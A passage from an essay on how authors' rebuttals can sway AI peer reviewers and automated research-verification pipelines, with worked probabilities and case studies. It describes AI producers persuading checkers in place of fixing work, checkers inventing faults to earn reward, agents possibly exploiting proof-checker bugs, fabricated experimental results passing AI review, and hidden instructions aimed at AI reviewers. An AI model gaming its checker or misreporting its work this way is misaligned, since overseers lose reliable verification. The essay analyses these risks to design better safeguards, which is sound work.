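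A separate decider has the wider job of weighing all the reviews and the authors' response and recommending a decision. Sahu and colleagues gave this job to the model that acted as area chair in their simulation. When it received reviews from all their AI reviewers, it matched ICLR's decisions on 81.8% of papers, compared with 75.1% for a simple majority vote. With smaller selections of reviewers, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 75%. The paper doesn't report how the decider would have done without the authors' response, so the benefit may come from combining many reviews rather than from any protection against persuasion. ICLR's new area chairs in 2026, who were human, did a similar job.

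For the electricity paper, the decider should receive the three rulings and the evidence behind them. If it also receives the authors' full response, they get a second chance to persuade a model to drop the scaling objection.

### Evidence the system has to open

Another rule is that the reviewer withdraws an objection only if the authors point to evidence against it. In the invented case, the reviewer could withdraw the holiday objection but would have to keep the scaling objection, because the authors answered it only with an assurance.

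Requiring authors to cite something isn't enough, though, since Sahu and colleagues' AI reviewers became less accurate even after responses that had to do so. A finding by Shapira and colleagues may help explain why. The result of a lookup tool that the model had called itself was among the most persuasive sources they tried, but most models were swayed nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had returned the same result. An author who writes "we reran this with five seeds and the result holds" could therefore persuade an AI reviewer almost as much as the rerun itself would.

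The system has to check the evidence itself. It should find the holiday results in Appendix D and quote them in its ruling. If the appendix covers only weekends, the objection stands. If the evidence is a proof, a proof checker can verify it, and if it is a program, the program can be rerun.

The models that Ma and colleagues tested failed to correct more than a third of their wrong answers, even when they had a relevant and accurate note. These were small models, and a current one would probably do better. A checking system can still be useful if it misses some corrections. If 80% of disputed objections are sound, a check that drops only half of the unsound ones improves the verdicts, as long as it wrongly drops fewer than one in eight of the sound ones.

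The rule puts some good responses at a disadvantage. An author may rightly answer that a requested experiment is outside the paper's scope, and there is no page to cite for that. Under rules as strict as AAAI's, authors may be unable to supply the evidence that would answer a criticism. In such cases, the system shouldn't treat a missing pointer as evidence that the reviewer is right.

### Two scores

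Publishing an AI reviewer's first score next to its revised one takes almost no effort. It doesn't stop the reviewer from backing down, but it lets an area chair see that the score changed. It also helps later research because, as Lu showed, researchers who have only the revised scores may pick a different model as the best predictor.

Comparing scores from before and after the rulings is more informative if the response can affect the second score only through those rulings. For the electricity paper, a system could score the paper using all three objections, then score it again using only those that survived, without seeing the response either time. If the holiday objection is dropped and the score rises from 5.0 to 5.2, the area chair can trace the increase to Appendix D. The scoring conditions need to match because, as Guo found, a model may rate a paper differently when it scores from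 its own written criticisms. Repeating both scorings several times would separate the effect of the rulings from noise. No published system appears to score papers this way.

This arrangement would be one way to tie scores to evidence, as Wang and colleagues recommend. A sceptic could reasonably answer that a conference with good rulings doesn't need a second score. An area chair learns more from knowing that the holiday objection failed and the scaling objection stands than from any number between 5 and 6.

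### Sending disputes to people

The system can't settle whether a 2% improvement matters from the material it can access. It could give the area chair the objection, the authors' argument and any facts it could confirm, such as how much earlier methods had improved on one another, and leave the judgment to the chair.

EquiReview-R ends each review by deciding to stop, continue with another round, or defer because the matter needs missing material or human expertise. It stopped on only 142 of the 271 papers (52%). A separate search found that 8 of those 142 reviews (5.6%) had missed or left open a serious fault. Stopping on more papers would have saved more work, but Zhang and colleagues could no longer have shown that the true rate of such failures was below 10%, the limit they had set in advance.

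Only 4% of the objections that began as unresolved stayed unresolved and serious. At about 17 objections per review, that is roughly 0.7 per paper. Area chairs at a conference the size of AAAI would have about 16,000 of these to decide, which seems manageable at less than one per paper. But author responses would add more disputes. Authors who realise that a deferred objection no longer counts against them would also have a reason to make every dispute look undecidable. One remedy is to keep a deferred objection visible, with its status, until a person rules on it.

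### What nobody has tested

No published trial has tested any of these procedures on AI reviews and real authors' responses to them, with experts checking which objections were sound. Rebuttal Bench comes closest for separate rulings because it uses real exchanges, but people wrote most of the reviews and the test is tiny. EquiReview-R worked on real papers but had no author responses. The evidence for a fresh judge comes from exam questions, and Sahu and colleagues' decider read responses written by a model. No trial has separately tested required pointers, paired scores or referral to people in a setting where authors could push back.

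A trial could use the planted errors suggested earlier and run the same objections and responses through each procedure. For a procedure that clears half of the unsound objections, the trial would test whether c, the share of sound objections it also clears, is below 12.5% when q = 0.8. If the true share were 5%, a trial with about 125 sound objections would have an 80% chance of showing that c is below this threshold. For disputes about importance or novelty, the trial would have to measure something else, such as whether area chairs reach the same decision from the system's summary as from the whole exchange.

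## What follows for systems that check research automatically

A conference can have people, rather than its AI reviewer, handle author responses, but an automated research system often has nobody to do this. One model produces a result, another criticises it, and the first answers, perhaps many times before a person sees anything. Each answer can sway the critic just as an author's response can sway a reviewer.

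### The steps of a verification pipeline

A verification pipeline is a sequence of automated steps that checks a research result. A typical one has four:

1. A producer creates the result, such as a proof, a program or a whole paper.
2. A checker looks for faults and writes objections.
3. The producer changes the work or argues that it needs no change.
4. A decider accepts the result, rejects it or sends it round again.

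One model may do several of these jobs. In *LLM-REVal*, DeepSeek-R1 played the reviewers, the authors who answered them and the area chair.

Suppose an agent reports that its new sorting program is 12% faster than the standard one, and the checker objects that the timing leaves out loading the data. The agent could revise its work by timing both programs again with loading included, which produces a new number that the pipeline can test. It could also argue that loading time has nothing to do with sorting, but that can change only the checker's opinion, not the program or the 12% figure.

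A pipeline can check whether the work changed, without any judgement, by comparing the files before and after the response. If the files are identical but the checker's score rises, the rise came from argument or noise. The argument is sometimes right, because checkers make mistakes, but a developer should know how many results passed this way.

Revisions also need checking, because a producer can satisfy an objection by claiming less. bigcompute-science, a small project that publishes mathematical computations, lists faults in its own results and what it did about each. It had claimed three-decimal accuracy for one result without analysing the error, so it hedged the stated precision and added a study of how the numbers converge. For another result, it had declared a list of exceptions complete without proof, and it relabelled the result as a conjecture. Both repairs are honest, but the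 second leaves a weaker claim. If the decider records only "passed", a later component may keep using the original claim.

### How far argument can move each check

Checks differ in how much room they leave for the producer to talk its way through.

| Check | What it settles | What remains open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim |
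| Rerun of supplied code | Whether the code gives the reported numbers | Whether the code does what the paper describes, and how close is close enough |
| Lookup of a reference | Whether the cited work exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| Judgement of design | Little, unless someone runs another experiment | Whether a comparison is fair or a control is needed |
| Judgement of novelty or importance | Whether a search finds an earlier version | Whether the earlier version is really the same, and whether the result matters |

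Lean, the proof checker that mathematicians use most, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. A small component called the kernel checks every step, regardless of how confident the author sounds. A proof with a gap doesn't compile unless the code openly marks the gap or assumes the missing step. Lean's placeholder for unfinished parts is `sorry`, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that one `sorry` in a minor lemma lets Lean accept every result that depends on that lemma. A pipeline can search for such shortcuts automatically.

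The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the one the paper claims to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a two-line example resembling Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would. A misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because its proof compiles too.

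Some formal statements are much easier to check than others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an AI-written proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that takes 199 pages on paper. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library, so a reader can check it quickly. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked them all. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false.

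The kernel is also software, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts the worry that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead, though Breitner has seen no agent do this unless somebody asked it to. Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that are unlikely to fail in the same way. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as standard set theory is consistent and its compiler works properly. Another is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, to guard against faults in that compiler. When the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians rechecked it with con-leche.

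A panel of language models seldom has this kind of independence, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Formal proof is also becoming available to ordinary authors. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model verify their own papers. If a reviewer calls a lemma false, the authors can now answer with a compiled proof of it. The reviewer then only has to check that the formal statement matches the lemma in the paper.

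Rerunning code leaves more room for argument. bigcompute-science reruns every submitted computation on its own machines to confirm the numbers, which should expose invented results. But a rerun would have reproduced the three unjustified decimals. When a program involves chance, the numbers won't match exactly, and somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Suppose an agent reports a gain of 2.0 points, and five reruns average 1.1 with a standard error of 0.4. The agent can say that the reruns confirmed the gain, while the checker can say that the gain nearly halved. Setting a threshold before the rerun settles this dispute and keeps the agent from arguing for a more lenient threshold afterwards.

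Objections to a study's design are harder to test, but a pipeline can often turn them into experiments it can run. If the checker flags an untuned competing method, the producer can tune it and report the new comparison. The decider should prefer that comparison to an explanation of why tuning wouldn't have mattered.

Novelty is hard to verify because a search can show that a result is old but can't prove that it is new. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* recounts how an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Checking formal proofs of all ten would not have exposed the error, because the proofs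 would have compiled whether or not the results were new.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how these checks work at scale. An internal model had written 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Journals could take years to review that many papers.

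OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

None of the three manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena, and OpenAI's checks before publication missed the error. It must therefore have been found by a person or a model reading the argument, or through an attempt to formalise it after release. A complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake, since a step with the wrong sign doesn't compile, so the weakness was that the proof checker hadn't been applied to the whole argument.

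The withdrawals alone don't show that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. There was only one error, and more than half of the papers had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one of those anyway. The formalised results deserve more trust because of how Lean checks proofs.

A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covers the main theorem, and says it will add more formalisations as it obtains them. A pipeline that recorded only whether a paper had compiling code would have marked all 290 as verified.

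OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A spokesperson said that OpenAI tries to fix errors and withdraws papers it can't repair. That policy doesn't include persuading readers that an error doesn't matter, and a pipeline could adopt the same rule for any fault that a check has confirmed.

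The withdrawals also show why a pipeline should record which results depend on which. According to Leech and colleagues, a proof in the same release about solving equations in fractions relies on two other new results from that release. If each of three results had an independent 2% chance of a fatal error, a conclusion that needed all three would have about a 6% chance of failing. With a record of dependencies, the system can reopen every affected result as soon as one is found to be wrong.

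The producer's own confidence can't replace any of this. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports on OpenAI's attempts at the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge. OpenAI thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but experts had already found a mistake in one it had been confident about.

### Checking the checker's objections

A checker can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this happens in training. DeepSeek rewarded a checker for giving each proof the right score (0, 0.5 or 1), so the checker could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while describing faults that weren't there. This is harmless to someone who only wants a score, but in a pipeline the producer will try to repair the imaginary faults, or will refute them easily and make the real flaw look refuted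 too.

DeepSeek addressed this with meta-verification, in which another model reads the proof and the checker's report, then judges whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. This judgement also counts towards the checker's reward. The average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier graded the reports itself, so some of the gain may reflect its blind spots. Meta-verification also works mainly on objections the checker raised, and doesn't find the faults it missed.

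DeepSeek then used the checker to train a model to write and criticise proofs. With a lot of computing power, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. Those results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

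Competition problems have solutions that a checker can expect to find. Research problems often don't, and flawed attempts are then far more common than correct ones. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which one component writes a solution, another checks it, and a third revises it until the check succeeds or the system gives up. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran it on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Human experts then graded 200 of the answers that had passed its checker:

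| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answering the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The checker was more useful than it appears from the first row. If it rejected no correct answers, then Aletheia produced no correct answer for about 637 problems, and the checker passed a flawed answer on 137 of them, or 22%. Most of the answers that passed were still wrong because so few correct ones existed. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, but the base rate of correct answers will matter whenever a pipeline works near the limit of its producer's ability.

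The 50 answers in the middle row have the same problem as a mismatched Lean statement. Their reasoning was valid, and a formal proof based on the same reading of the question would have compiled. Only a comparison with the question people cared about revealed the mistake.

Sometimes the false claim comes from the task. *BrokenMath* (2025) took problems from recent mathematics competitions, altered them so that the statements were false, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Better prompts and further training reduced that rate, but not to zero. GPT-5 is now well out of date, but the same test design can be used on pipelines. The instruction "prove this lemma" pushes a producer towards giving a proof whether or not one exists, and "verify this proof" also leads a checker to start by assuming the lemma is true. Asking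 the model to "prove or disprove" the statement avoids suggesting the answer, and developers can also have a separate component search for counterexamples.

### Repeated rounds

A pipeline that sends failed work round again gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If a flawed paper passes each round with chance r, and the rounds are independent, it passes at least once in k rounds with chance

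1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With r = 0.2 and k = 5, this probability is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. A checker that stops four out of five flawed papers on one attempt stops only about a third of them when the producer can try five times.

Extra attempts also make sound papers more likely to pass, so it helps to ask how strongly a pass indicates that a paper is sound. Suppose sound papers pass a single review 70% of the time. The last column divides their pass rate by that of flawed papers.

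| Rule | Flawed papers that pass | Sound papers that pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |
| Up to five reviews, one pass is enough | 67% | 99.8% | 1.5 |
| Five reviews, at least three passes needed | 6% | 84% | 14 |

The last two rules can use the same five reviews, but a pass is nearly worthless as evidence if the reviews are treated as retries and much stronger if they are treated as votes. A pipeline should therefore keep the results of failed rounds and show them to whoever makes the decision.

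DeepSeek's competition system went further, stopping early only when a proof had passed all 64 of its checks. If the checks were independent, a flawed proof with a 90% chance of passing each one would pass all 64 about 0.1% of the time. But a correct proof with a 99% chance of passing each check would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

Real rounds aren't independent, because a model that can't detect a certain kind of flaw will miss it every time. In the extreme case, 20% of flawed papers always pass and the rest never do, so allowing retries lets no more of them through and taking votes catches no more of them. Argument makes retries more harmful, because a producer that reads each rejection can choose its next response to suit the checker, and r then rises from round to round.

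The formula also assumes that the paper stays the same, but in *LLM-REVal* papers changed between rounds. A model wrote 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. In the first round, AI reviewers accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. A model then used the reviews to revise the rejected papers and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in all. By the third round, the reviewers had accepted every model-written paper.

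Retries alone could explain much of this apparent improvement. If each round had accepted 78% of its papers, only about one of the 100 model-written papers would have remained after three rounds, even with no revision. The rejected papers were probably weaker than average, so the revisions may well have helped. Human annotators examined 230 objections to the 22 model-written papers that had failed the first round. They set aside 56 that no change of wording could fix, and found improvement on 81 of the other 174. The papers were therefore accepted even though about two thirds of the objections either showed no improvement or couldn't be fixed by rewording.

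The human-written papers depart from independence in the opposite direction. If each round had accepted 49% of papers regardless of earlier rejections, only one of the 35 that entered the second round would have remained unaccepted after the sixth. Four or five did, about 5% of the human-written papers. The AI reviewers evidently kept rejecting the same ones, often papers about risks, bias or limitations. ICLR's human reviewers had given these papers middling scores and accepted one of them.

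The acceptance rates are much more worrying because the producer in *LLM-REVal* predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, to save time. The AI reviewers accepted 78 of these papers in the first round and all 100 by the third. The study wasn't designed to test whether reviewers could detect invented results, and human reviewers who read only the text might have missed them too. Trying to rerun a single experiment from any of the papers would have revealed that its results were made up.

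To stop work from passing just because its producer keeps resubmitting it, the decider can keep every objection open until a revision or a check resolves it. It can also limit the number of rounds and count resubmissions of the same result under a new title toward that limit. A fresh checker in each round isn't influenced by earlier conversation, but unless it receives the list of open objections, the producer effectively gets another chance to have them missed.

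### Models as authors and reviewers

The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, used AI models as both authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete papers, each with an AI system as its main author. Three models scored every paper from 1 to 6. A human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews, then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. The organisers considered both the AI and human reviews and accepted 48 papers.

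| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned to match human scores on ICLR papers. Gemini still missed the human score by more than half the scale. The gap is somewhat inflated, because the human experts saw only papers that the models had scored highly. But Gemini also called one paper "groundbreaking" and technically flawless when the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. Bianchi and colleagues describe no stage at which authors answered their reviews, so the conference provides no evidence of how models argue with one another.

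The AI reviewers did better with contradictions inside a paper. One found that the text gave a statistic as 0.0148 and a table gave it as 0.005. An objection like this is almost as hard to dispute as a failed rerun, because anyone can compare the two numbers.

The organisers also ran an inexpensive automated check that searched the web for every reference. It found no problem in 111 papers, or 44%, and flagged at least one reference in each of the others. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but the author can settle this by supplying a copy. Some authors will also try to manipulate AI reviewers, for instance with hidden instructions, so a pipeline has to screen submissions before any model reviews them.

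Argument between models will become more common as systems for writing author responses improve. Two of these systems are called RebuttalAgent. The one in *Paper2Rebuttal* plans its answer around evidence from the paper and the literature. The one in *Dancing in Chains* (2026) first infers what the reviewer is thinking, then picks a persuasion strategy and writes a response to fit. The difference matters for a producer in a pipeline because an answer built around evidence gives the decider something to check, while one built around the reviewer's state of mind may only make the checker easier to sway.

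A developer could accidentally train a producer to persuade the checker instead of fixing the work. If training rewards the producer whenever the checker withdraws an objection, the producer will learn whichever method is easier, and arguing is usually easier than redoing an experiment. The reward should depend on a check that doesn't use the producer's explanation, such as a compiled proof, a rerun, or a judge given only the revised work and the original objection.

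Models can also learn from author responses which objections are worth making. *RbtAct* (2026) uses the responses to separate comments that led authors to revise, or to plan specific revisions, from comments that authors only defended against. *GoodPoint* (2026) uses them to judge whether a comment was valid and whether the authors acted on it. Both then train models to write more useful comments. This makes better use of author responses than copying score changes does, because it assesses each objection separately.

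But authors don't always act on the most important comments. Almost every author will add a missing citation, because it takes five minutes. An author who is told that the main comparison is invalid has a strong reason to dispute it, especially if the reviewer is right. A model trained on authors' reactions could therefore learn to make many small requests that authors readily accept, and to avoid objections serious enough to get the paper rejected. Participants in the AAAI trial already thought that AI reviews focused too much on minor points.

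Automated pipelines can produce better training data than conferences because they can test many objections. If a checker flags a program as reading its own test data, the pipeline can remove that access and rerun the program to see whether the result holds. If it flags a step in a proof as wrong, the pipeline can try to formalise the step or find a counterexample. The test result then determines whether the objection is labelled correct, regardless of what the author thought of it.
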